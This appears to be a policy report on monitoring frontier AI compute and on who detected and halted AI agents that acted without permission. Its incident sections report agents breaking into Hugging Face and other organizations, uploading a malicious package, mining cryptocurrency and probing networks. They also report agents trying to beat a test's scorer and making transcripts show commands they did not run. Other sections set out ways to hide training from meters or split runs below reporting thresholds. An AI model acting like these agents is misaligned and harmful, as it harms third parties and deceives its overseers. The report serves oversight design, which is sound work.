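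Putting a probe on every chip at Abilene would be a huge undertaking. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using one power meter for the whole facility instead. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Inference doesn't usually produce such a regular pattern, because users' requests start and finish at different times. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Many utility meters couldn't detect the pattern because they only record a total every 15 minutes.

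In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so an inspector who responded to every alert would investigate about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this number by combining the meter's readings over a day. In 2,000 simulated days with no hidden run, they got three false alarms. With the best disguise they found, training went undetected in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still detected 87% of runs disguised this way. In a small experiment, that disguise also nearly doubled the computing power needed to train a model to the same standard.

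These results come from a model of a data center, because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. Other regular loads, including some large batches of inference, could also set off the detector. The detector is meant for a site whose operator claims to do only inference. Finding OpenAI training at Abilene would surprise nobody, and the meter wouldn't show which of several runs it had detected or how large that run was. The method would better suit a site like Colossus 1, which Anthropic reportedly uses for inference.

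Network traffic gives a clearer signal than power. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured about 1 gigabyte per second between two machines during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference, roughly 100,000 times less. Training produces more traffic because copies of a model have to exchange their proposed adjustments, whereas copies that serve users can work separately. But the test involved only four chips, and the monitoring software ran on the inspected company's machines, a setup that Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable."

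### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Most of this research separates conventional training from inference, but overseers are increasingly concerned about reinforcement learning, which combines the two. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning spends most of its running time generating the model's attempts at practice tasks. For much of the day, a cluster doing reinforcement learning could therefore look like one answering customers' questions.

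None of the four 2026 studies tests whether a classifier can tell the two apart. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their 867 training runs has no category for reinforcement learning, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three other kinds of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated conventional training and fine-tuning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that their method may fail on reinforcement learning and leave the question for later work. The four studies' accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well an overseer at the provider could find a run like the one OpenAI has asked METR to examine.

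Network traffic may offer other clues to whether a cluster is doing reinforcement learning or serving customers. In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts need fresh copies of the weights as training proceeds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading a model causes a distinct burst of traffic. A service for customers would presumably reload its model less often. It would also exchange data steadily with the outside world, and providers already meter that traffic and sometimes bill for it. A busy cluster with little outside traffic might be doing reinforcement learning, but it might also be testing a model or running agents for the developer's own staff. Somebody would have to test these clues before a regulator could rely on them.

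A more direct method would be to check whether the weights in the chips' memory are changing, which happens during any kind of training but not during inference. This would require far more intrusive access than reading a meter. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as moderately feasible and think it could take up to three years to develop. They reject the simpler idea of checking the precision of the numbers, because developers now use low-precision numbers for training as well as inference.

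Compute accounting is less affected by the problem. The provider still bills for the chip-hours spent generating attempts, whatever the task looks like. But it can't tell how many of the billed hours went to reinforcement learning and how many to serving customers unless the developer declares it.

### What stays hidden

Even with a perfect classifier, the overseer would learn only that a customer had trained some kind of model, how long the training took, and roughly how many operations it used. The overseer wouldn't learn the purpose of the run. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same model on the same number of chips for a week, one on medical notes and the other on malicious software. Their bills would be identical, and their power and traffic readings would probably be very similar.

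The overseer also can't see the training data, the evaluation results or the model's behavior. They might notice from the provider's records that a run had stopped, but they would have to ask the developer whether a cable had failed or staff had stopped the run because the model was doing something alarming.

More sensitive measurements could also expose a developer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips revealed a model's structure and weights, and even some of the text that users had entered. A fast probe on a developer's chips might therefore be used for industrial espionage. A regulator could specify a slower probe, which may reduce the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in every 256. But even slow measurements might be useful to a competitor that owned the building, as SpaceXAI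 does at Colossus 2.

### Locking the operator out and proving facts

Confidential computing could make some of the hidden facts available. With it, the chip runs the customer's program in a protected area where even the provider's administrators can't read the code or data. Developers have good reason to want this, since it protects their weights from a dishonest technician or an intruder in the provider's systems.

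The same hardware can give outsiders evidence of which software it ran. When a program starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. If both match, the regulator knows, without reading the customer's data, that the chip ran the approved program unaltered.

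For example, a developer and a regulator could agree on a test for dangerous cyber abilities. The developer would run the test in the protected area, and the chip would sign the score and a fingerprint of the model's weights. The regulator would receive only the signed score and fingerprint. It could later ask for the fingerprint of the model that customers were using and compare the two, which would show whether the developer had changed the model after it passed the test.

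A developer could use the same approach to show that it had left certain data out of a training run, or how much computing power it had used. But signing a result doesn't make a poor test informative, and it doesn't prove that the developer did nothing else on other machines.

If a customer uses confidential computing only for secrecy, the provider has less information than before. It would still have invoices, power readings and the volume of network traffic, but it couldn't open the protected area even under a court order. A law that relied on providers would therefore need to specify which facts developers must prove before they hide their code from the provider.

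By March 2024, Nvidia's H100 and server processors from AMD and Intel included such protection, and cloud companies were increasingly offering it. According to Heim and colleagues, nobody had yet fully validated its use for proving facts about AI models in commercial operation. Work on training was less advanced than work on evaluations, and one proposed way of verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive material with the verifier.

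Later in 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon for evaluations, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Saleh K. raises similar doubts in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), arguing that current chips provide few readings that an outsider can trust, and that a capable adversary can modify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-proof readings, a signed connection to the verifier and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. They describe building this as a challenge for hardware engineers.

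A more ambitious design would add a separate, tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how these processors could issue receipts for the data they had processed and what they had done with it. A chain of receipts could show how a finished model was produced. The proposal leaves some problems open, including how to stop a developer from passing off the results of undeclared computing as training data. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but a regulator writing rules now would be wise not to count on it.

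### What a person on the floor adds

An overseer could study most of this information at the provider's head office, but someone on the data center floor has to confirm that the data come from the right machines and that the list of machines is complete. This involves four main jobs.

**Chip counts.** Compute accounting starts with the number of chips and their peak speed. An inspector can check both by comparing the serial numbers and models of a random sample of machines with the inventory. If one in a hundred declared machines were missing or of the wrong type, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Undeclared machines are harder to find because they aren't in the inventory. An inspector would have to walk through every hall and account for the power going to each. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, a hidden hall with 50,000 H100-equivalents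 would use about 40 megawatts, or 5% of the site's total. That is too small a share for a satellite estimate to detect, but it would be hard to hide from an inspector with access to the electrical room.

**Cabling.** Traffic monitors measure only the connections they are attached to. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's scheme, the company under inspection has to vouch that its software covers every link between machines. An inspector can trace the cables to look for any that aren't on the plan, and could also check network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. The Substack author nacicankaya estimates in *Research Note* that taps on the connections between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the much busier connections inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million.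 These are one researcher's estimates, but the difference is large enough to suggest starting with the outside connections.

**Tamper checks.** Independent meters and probes remove the need to trust the company's readings, as long as the company doesn't tamper with them. Gargiulo and Kulp think their probe would probably require continuous monitoring on site. A well-sealed facility meter might need less attention, but an inspector would still have to check its location. Equipment between the meter and the chips can smooth out the rhythm the meter is meant to detect. Operators may install such equipment for innocent reasons, such as protecting the electricity grid. Someone on site could find it and have the meter moved closer to the chips.

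Access logs, which show who entered each hall and opened each rack, could help investigators work out how someone stole a model's weights or altered a machine. The provider can send the logs anywhere, but a person on site can also compare them with camera footage and maintenance orders, and can notice entrances they miss, such as a loading door with no badge reader.

Unannounced visits would be enough for much of this work. At New Carlisle, an inspector could have found out in a day whether seven or 18 buildings were running in November 2026. A permanent post makes more sense while a site is growing quickly, or where technicians replace so many failed parts that an inventory is soon out of date. It would also help where the developer owns the machines and could falsify the digital records.

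## Who detected and who halted AI agents that acted without permission

Logs and inspections help only if someone notices a problem in time. Three incidents made public between December 2025 and August 2026 give a rough idea of who notices. In each, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) did things nobody had asked for while a developer was testing or training them. The companies that ran the agents wrote most of the published accounts, and outsiders have checked only parts of them.

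### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran as agents in the company's own research environment, at least part of which was on a public cloud. They reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

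Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, puts the detection earlier that week, which was at most five days after the break-in began. The company's monitoring software uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts. Staff then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 logged actions and reconstruct what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched. Staff still couldn't tell which model was behind the attack.

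OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in the research environment, where agents were by then attacking the company's infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

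It could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own timeline includes three:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
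- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software service, staff discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at that time about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

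A resident overseer at OpenAI who received the same security alerts would probably have known about the agents' behavior by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. This inference depends on the overseer's assignment, since an evaluator who had come to study a finished model might never have seen the alerts. Knowing might not have been enough to prevent the break-in, because OpenAI's staff knew and let the run continue. An outsider with no test results to wait for might have been more suspicious, but might also have accepted that agents in a hacking test were bound to look like hackers.

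An overseer at the cloud provider would have had much less evidence. OpenAI's report mentions no alert from a provider. Connections to Hugging Face would have looked ordinary, since OpenAI was a customer. A provider's logs would probably have recorded the agents' changes to settings in OpenAI's cloud account on 19 July, but the break-in was over by then. The agents had also run code inside a customer's workspace at Modal, another cloud company. Modal confirmed that its platform was intact, and nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that Modal noticed the agents.

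### The records that explained it

Hugging Face's logs showed what the agents did, but the explanation of why they did it came from records OpenAI held. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive.

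The design of the test explains part of this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat. An investigator with only a provider's invoices, power readings and traffic volumes could not have discovered this.

METR's investigation is also the best evidence so far of what outsiders can do on a developer's premises. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, and METR expanded and revised its findings considerably. METR said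 OpenAI was cooperative, but the company's first selection still gave an incomplete picture.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though METR found only small tests of this trick. METR could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. It also needed special permission to analyze the material, because the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models interfered at first. Hugging Face had a similar problem when commercial models refused to process its attack logs, so it switched to an openly released model on its own machines. A resident overseer would benefit from arranging such a model before an incident.

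METR's work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes, so the dates on which OpenAI noticed things come mostly from OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face's disclosure independently establishes a few of them.

### Three months unnoticed in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement of the break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations across six of them. The tests were supposed to be offline exercises against fictional targets. They ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run such tests.

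The earliest incidents dated from April, so some went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and found all three incidents within a day. It told Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The transcripts contained the evidence, so a resident overseer at Anthropic could in principle have found it months earlier. But a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs. The overseer would have needed to run an automated search or ask whether anyone was monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring could have exposed the problem sooner.

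A cloud provider hosting the test machines might have recorded their outside connections, but it would have had no reason to think the connections were forbidden. Irregular knew what the test was meant to contain, so it was better placed to notice them, but it missed them too. When a developer outsources its testing, an overseer at the developer probably needs the right to see the testing firm's records as well.

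The quickest detection came from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which had no connection to the tests. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package there, and PyPI's automated security removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Like Hugging Face, PyPI could detect the harmful activity without knowing that a developer's test had caused it.

Anthropic seems to have come to see the incidents as more serious. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." An overseer who read only the audit reports would presumably have missed the misalignment too.

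The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a related case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Because the institute was running the test, it didn't have to rely on Anthropic to learn what had happened.

### A firewall alert at Alibaba Cloud

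The strongest evidence for monitoring from the provider's side comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba-affiliated team's paper on training a model called ROME. A firewall managed by Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their reinforcement learning records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused the traffic. Nobody had asked it to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks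 didn't require it.

An overseer at Alibaba Cloud with access to the firewall alerts would probably have known as soon as the team did, perhaps sooner, but only that a customer's servers were misbehaving. Even the researchers, who had the training records, misread the alerts at first. Compute accounting probably wouldn't have helped, since the provider would bill the same chip-hours whether the chips were training a model or mining cryptocurrency.

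Several details weaken this case as support for the provider. Alibaba Cloud and the research team have the same parent company, so comparing records may have been easier for them than it would be for Amazon and Anthropic. A managed firewall can send its alerts straight to the customer, so although the provider's equipment raised the alarm, the paper doesn't show that anyone on the provider's staff saw it first. The paper's account of the incident doesn't include the date or who stopped the runs.

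### Who would have known sooner

The last column of this table is inference. It assumes that each overseer could access the alerts and logs at their location and had time to read them.

| Incident | Where the agents ran | Who noticed first, and when | Records that explained it | Who stopped it | Which resident would probably have known sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's research environment, partly on a public cloud | Hugging Face, within five days; OpenAI suspected its own agents after nine | OpenAI's transcripts and the agents' messages | Hugging Face removed the intruders; OpenAI later stopped the tests | One at the developer, by 27 June; one at the provider probably not |
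| Anthropic's tests | Irregular's test environment | Anthropic, after about three months for the earliest | Anthropic's transcripts | PyPI removed one package; one model stopped by itself; Anthropic halted its cyber tests | One at the developer, but only with an automated search; one at the provider probably not |
| ROME | Training servers on Alibaba Cloud | The provider's firewall; the delay is unclear | The team's training records and model logs, matched to the firewall's times | Unclear | One at the provider, perhaps slightly, though without knowing the cause |

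In every incident, the developer had the explanation for what happened, which is a reason to place an overseer there. But most of the early warnings came from ordinary security monitoring, such as Hugging Face's detection software, Alibaba Cloud's firewall and OpenAI's monitoring tool. If an overseer at a developer had received test results and model transcripts but no security alerts, they would have missed the earliest signs of both the Hugging Face and ROME incidents.

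Three incidents are too few to show how often oversight at each location would work, and the selection is probably biased. Developers wrote up these cases, while a provider that quietly closes a suspicious account may have no reason to publish anything. These developers were also fairly open about what they found, so the incidents don't test the main argument for using a provider's records, which is that a dishonest developer could hide a whole training run.

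### Stopping the agents

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI later said it was developing a way to halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task, so it presumably had no reliable way to do so in July.

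A compute provider could probably have suspended the account within minutes of deciding to. That would have stopped the agents, but also any unrelated research in the same account and possibly the investigation. Cutting the power would have been cruder and could have destroyed evidence in the machines' memory that the investigators needed. When OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, it kept a copy of the stored data.

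Cutting only the network connection does less damage. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from workloads in the affected environment. This protects outsiders and leaves the records intact, although agents can still do harm inside the network. A provider could impose much the same block on a customer's account, and this may be the most useful power for an overseer there. The block wouldn't suit a cluster that serves customers, because the service would stop.

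The developer can be more precise, but this took OpenAI some time:

- On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running at all.
- By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of internal research models.
- On 25 July it stopped training and inference for the main model involved, and for models derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain why any of this was still running two days after the reported shutdown.
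- On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which staff had overlooked because it got little use.

A provider couldn't have singled out that model family without looking into the customer's code or data. But suspending the whole account would also have stopped the forgotten checkpoint, if it was running there. Account suspension is therefore useful when the developer isn't sure where every copy is.

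OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June and decided not to, so a faster switch at the data center would have made no difference unless someone was willing to use it. The person most likely to have a reason to use it would have been an overseer at the developer who had seen the alert and could order a halt.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. No outsider appears to have tested this claim. Paging a resident overseer at the same time would take almost no extra effort, and would let someone outside the company object if staff again decided to carry on.

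Part of the attack on Hugging Face may have ended without anyone halting it. Many of the agents' runs finished on 12 July, and METR couldn't establish why so many stopped then.

### What the two companies paused

After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work and continued the rest. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported OpenAI's announcement of 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning intended for deployment. OpenAI also tightened its rules for Astra, a group of models that it thinks may have a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and evaluations met the new security requirements and could go ahead, while many other workloads would stay paused until it moved them to stricter environments. It planned to move safety and alignment work first.

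Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the pause on in-house tests of unreleased models was brief. Anthropic also suspended those models' higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by early September. Some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring tools, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site.

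The table's last column is again inference, and it assumes an overseer who can read the provider's records and inspect the machines.

| What stopped | What continued | What an overseer at the data center could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training and inference for the main model in the Hugging Face incident | Work on other models, under new restrictions | Very little, because a provider can't tell one model from another |
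| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for deployment, for two weeks | Other training and research | Whether activity fell on clusters that OpenAI had named; OpenAI could have given the chips other work |
| OpenAI: many Astra workloads, until they moved | Astra work that already met the new rules | Whether the new clusters restricted outside connections as OpenAI said |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations | Other tests and training | Very little, because these tests may use only a small share of the chips |
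| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | Other reinforcement learning | Almost nothing, because the chips would be just as busy with different practice tasks |

Press reports differed on how much training Anthropic had paused. Nolan (2026) wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, while Axios described a pause limited to certain environments. If Anthropic had stopped training altogether, an overseer at the data center might have seen clusters go idle or switch to other work. In a narrower pause, staff could have just removed some tasks from a list. Someone would have to read the training run's configuration records, which the developer holds, to find out which account was right.

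Even an idle cluster wouldn't prove that the developer had paused, since a hardware fault would look much the same. A developer that did pause would naturally use its expensive computing power for something else, such as inference, so a busy cluster wouldn't prove that it had broken its promise.

OpenAI's rules for Astra would have been easier to check from the provider's side. The company's plan to secure its research clusters relies on firewalls, limits on outgoing connections and isolated machines. These show up in network settings and traffic, some of which the provider also controls or records. An overseer at the provider could compare the promised restrictions with the actual ones. The overseer would still need OpenAI to identify the Astra workloads, and any workload OpenAI left out could keep running elsewhere.

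No outsider appears to have publicly confirmed any of these pauses. METR came closest, in the case of the internal research model. Its investigators couldn't use the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR's team was last on OpenAI's premises on 15 and 16 August, two days before the company announced its training pause, but METR's agreement didn't cover checking what OpenAI had stopped. Neither company had yet let in the embedded evaluators that both would promise in September.

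Checking a selective pause properly would first require the developer's list of runs, its instructions to staff, and evidence from it of which environments were in use before and after the pause. The provider's records could then show whether a cluster the developer had declared idle was actually idle. Anthropic's pause on certain environments would produce no such discrepancy.

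## One model trained and run across many sites

A developer that has promised to pause could also move the work to another provider, and OpenAI and Anthropic have many to choose from. In June 2026, Epoch AI's table of large data centers linked OpenAI to five working sites, Anthropic to six and Google DeepMind to 13. The true numbers are probably higher, because Epoch estimated that its database covered about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March.

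Anthropic is adding capacity especially quickly. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the deals, and ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) puts their combined capacity at 14.8 gigawatts. That is close to the 15.7 gigawatts of computing hardware at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's latest list, though Anthropic will receive the contracted capacity over several years and the two figures may not measure power in the same way.

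The table below shows some of the main contracts. The newer details come from IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*, UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded* and ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. The Oracle total comes from AIStockWire's online tally, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts contracts at their maximum value.

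| Developer | Supplier | Size of contract | Where the machines are | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion | New Carlisle, Indiana, and other sites | Amazon's Trainium |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | At least Colossus 1 and 2, Tennessee | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Nscale | $45 billion over six years (reported) | West Virginia | Nvidia |
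| Anthropic | Lambda | $35 billion (reported) | Nueces County, Texas | Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | Abilene, Texas, with 4.5 gigawatts more planned at other US sites | Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Mostly undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts | Several data centers, from 2027 | AMD |

The kinds of chips at a site affect what work a developer can run there. Trainium, Nvidia and AMD chips need different software, so a developer would usually keep one training run on one kind of chip. But it can adapt the finished model to run on the others. For example, Anthropic could train a model on Trainium chips in Indiana and use it to answer customers' questions on Nvidia chips in Memphis.

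Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements with 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. After that, an overseer posted to a SpaceX data center could lose the ability to observe Anthropic's work within about three months. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so a post at one of those companies would probably last longer.

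### After the first large run

According to UA.News, Oracle says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene. An overseer there would have been at the right site for the training, but could easily have missed what happened to the model afterward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran in a research environment partly on a public cloud, and Anthropic's misdirected cyber tests ran in another company's environment.

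Moving a model takes little time. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is a 2-terabyte file, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy in under three minutes. The developer could then run evaluations, post-training and internal work at the new location, and nothing would change at the site where it trained the model.

Reinforcement learning is especially easy to spread across sites. The machines that generate attempts only have to receive updated weights and send back text and scores. In May 2025 Prime Intellect, a US company, released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights whose reinforcement learning used machines supplied by independent contributors around the world. The model was far smaller than a frontier model, but a large developer with private links between its sites would have an easier job than Prime Intellect did.

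### Training over long distances

The first large run is harder to spread across sites. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites exchange their proposed adjustments after every step to keep the copies identical. For the trillion-weight model, each site would send about 2 terabytes per step. If a step took ten seconds and the exchange had to keep pace, the link would need to carry 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. If the sites instead trained separately for 100 steps between exchanges, the average would fall to 16 gigabits per second, although the model might learn a little less from the same data.

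Developers have trained single models across several data centers since at least 2023. In December of that year, Google reported that it had trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers, keeping the copies of the model synchronized throughout. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers at once. Neither company gave the distances between the data centers, which may have been close together.

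In November 2025 Microsoft announced a longer link, a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin, about 700 miles apart, so that a single training job could use both. Microsoft was describing what the network could do, not reporting a finished run. Epoch AI's table shows no working AI chips at the Wisconsin site until April 2026.

Google appears to be doing something similar over shorter distances. *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks groups of linked campuses as single "AI supercomputers", with Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, at the top.

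Public measurements of how distance affects training are scarce, and the best-known ones are over a year old. Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips in two data centers about 1,000 km apart, at 96% of the efficiency of a single site. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using machines on three continents contributed by 30 providers. The machines spent 83% to 96% of their time computing, depending on how far apart they were. But the run used about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold of 10²⁶.

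Neither test found a distance at which training stops working, but both were far below frontier scale. In June 2026 Epoch AI still considered linking several campuses into one cluster uncommon, and described the demonstrations so far as below frontier scale. A regulator should probably assume that a frontier developer can train across distant sites if it is willing to pay for the network, even if most runs still take place on one campus.

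### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Suppose a law requires compute providers to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations for a training run. A developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ and divides it equally among four providers:

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 = 7.5 × 10²⁵

Each provider would see three-quarters of the reportable amount. With 16-bit arithmetic and 34% utilization, each share would take about 29,000 H100s for 90 days. The split wouldn't look suspicious, because OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from several suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons.

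The developer doesn't even need a fast link between the four providers. It could train at the first one until it had used 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, then copy the latest checkpoint to the second and continue there. The checkpoint would be several times larger than the weights alone because it would include the training software's working records, but copying it should still take less than an hour on the 100-gigabit link. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 115,000 H100s for roughly three weeks at each provider. Limits on long-distance training therefore offer little protection against splitting.

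### What a central register would miss

If providers reported at a lower threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, officials could add up the four shares in a central register. They would need a standard way to convert hours on Trainium, Nvidia and AMD chips into operations, and the providers would have to identify the customer consistently even if it used a different subsidiary for each contract.

Officials would also have to avoid counting the same computing twice. For example, Epoch AI lists CoreWeave as the owner of a site called Helios and Microsoft as its user. If Microsoft rented those chips to a developer, CoreWeave and Microsoft might both report the same hours.

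The bigger weakness is that a large developer's total reveals little about its individual runs. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 could perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in about nine days. A register would be more useful for finding a company that nobody had considered a frontier developer.

Such a company could also split the work among more providers. With 31, each provider's share of the example run would be just under 10²⁵ operations, which about 3,700 H100s could do in 90 days. Dividing a run this large among so many companies would be slow and expensive, and each added provider means more people who could notice. But INTELLECT-1 shows that splitting up training this way is technically possible for a small model.

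### Thresholds on the rate of computing

A regulator could instead require providers to report any customer whose chips exceed a certain speed, however long the customer uses them. The provider would know the speed as soon as it allocated the machines, whereas a 90-day run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations at a single provider would take 30 days to pass 10²⁶.

The table compares the cluster speed in California's SB 1047, 10²⁰ operations per second, with a stricter limit of 10¹⁹ for the same run. The speeds are the chips' peak in 8-bit arithmetic, as in Epoch AI's figures.

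| How the developer arranges the run | H100s at each provider | Peak speed at each provider | Over 10²⁶ operations at any provider? | Over 10²⁰ per second? | Over 10¹⁹ per second? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, 90 days | 115,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | Yes, after 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Four providers in turn, 90 days in all | 115,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four providers at once, 90 days | 29,000 | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | No | No | Yes |
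| Four providers at once, 17 months | 5,000 | Just under 10¹⁹ | No | No | No |

The stricter limit would catch every arrangement except the slowest. A company that took 17 months to avoid a report would probably end up with an outdated model, so most commercial developers wouldn't bother, though a more patient government or criminal group might.

However, about 5,000 H100s are enough to reach 10¹⁹ operations per second. Many companies that only run other people's models and some research centers would exceed that threshold. Officials would then have to investigate many innocent customers or find a reason to exempt them. A speed threshold adds almost nothing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are always above it.

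### Declarations by the developer

Only the developer can easily tell officials that four jobs at four providers belong to one run. A law could require it to declare each large run in advance, listing the providers it would use and the number of operations it expected at each. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could collect such declarations from customers and use them as a reference when classifying workloads. In the example, each provider would confirm 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the four entries in the register would add up to the declared 3 × 10²⁶.

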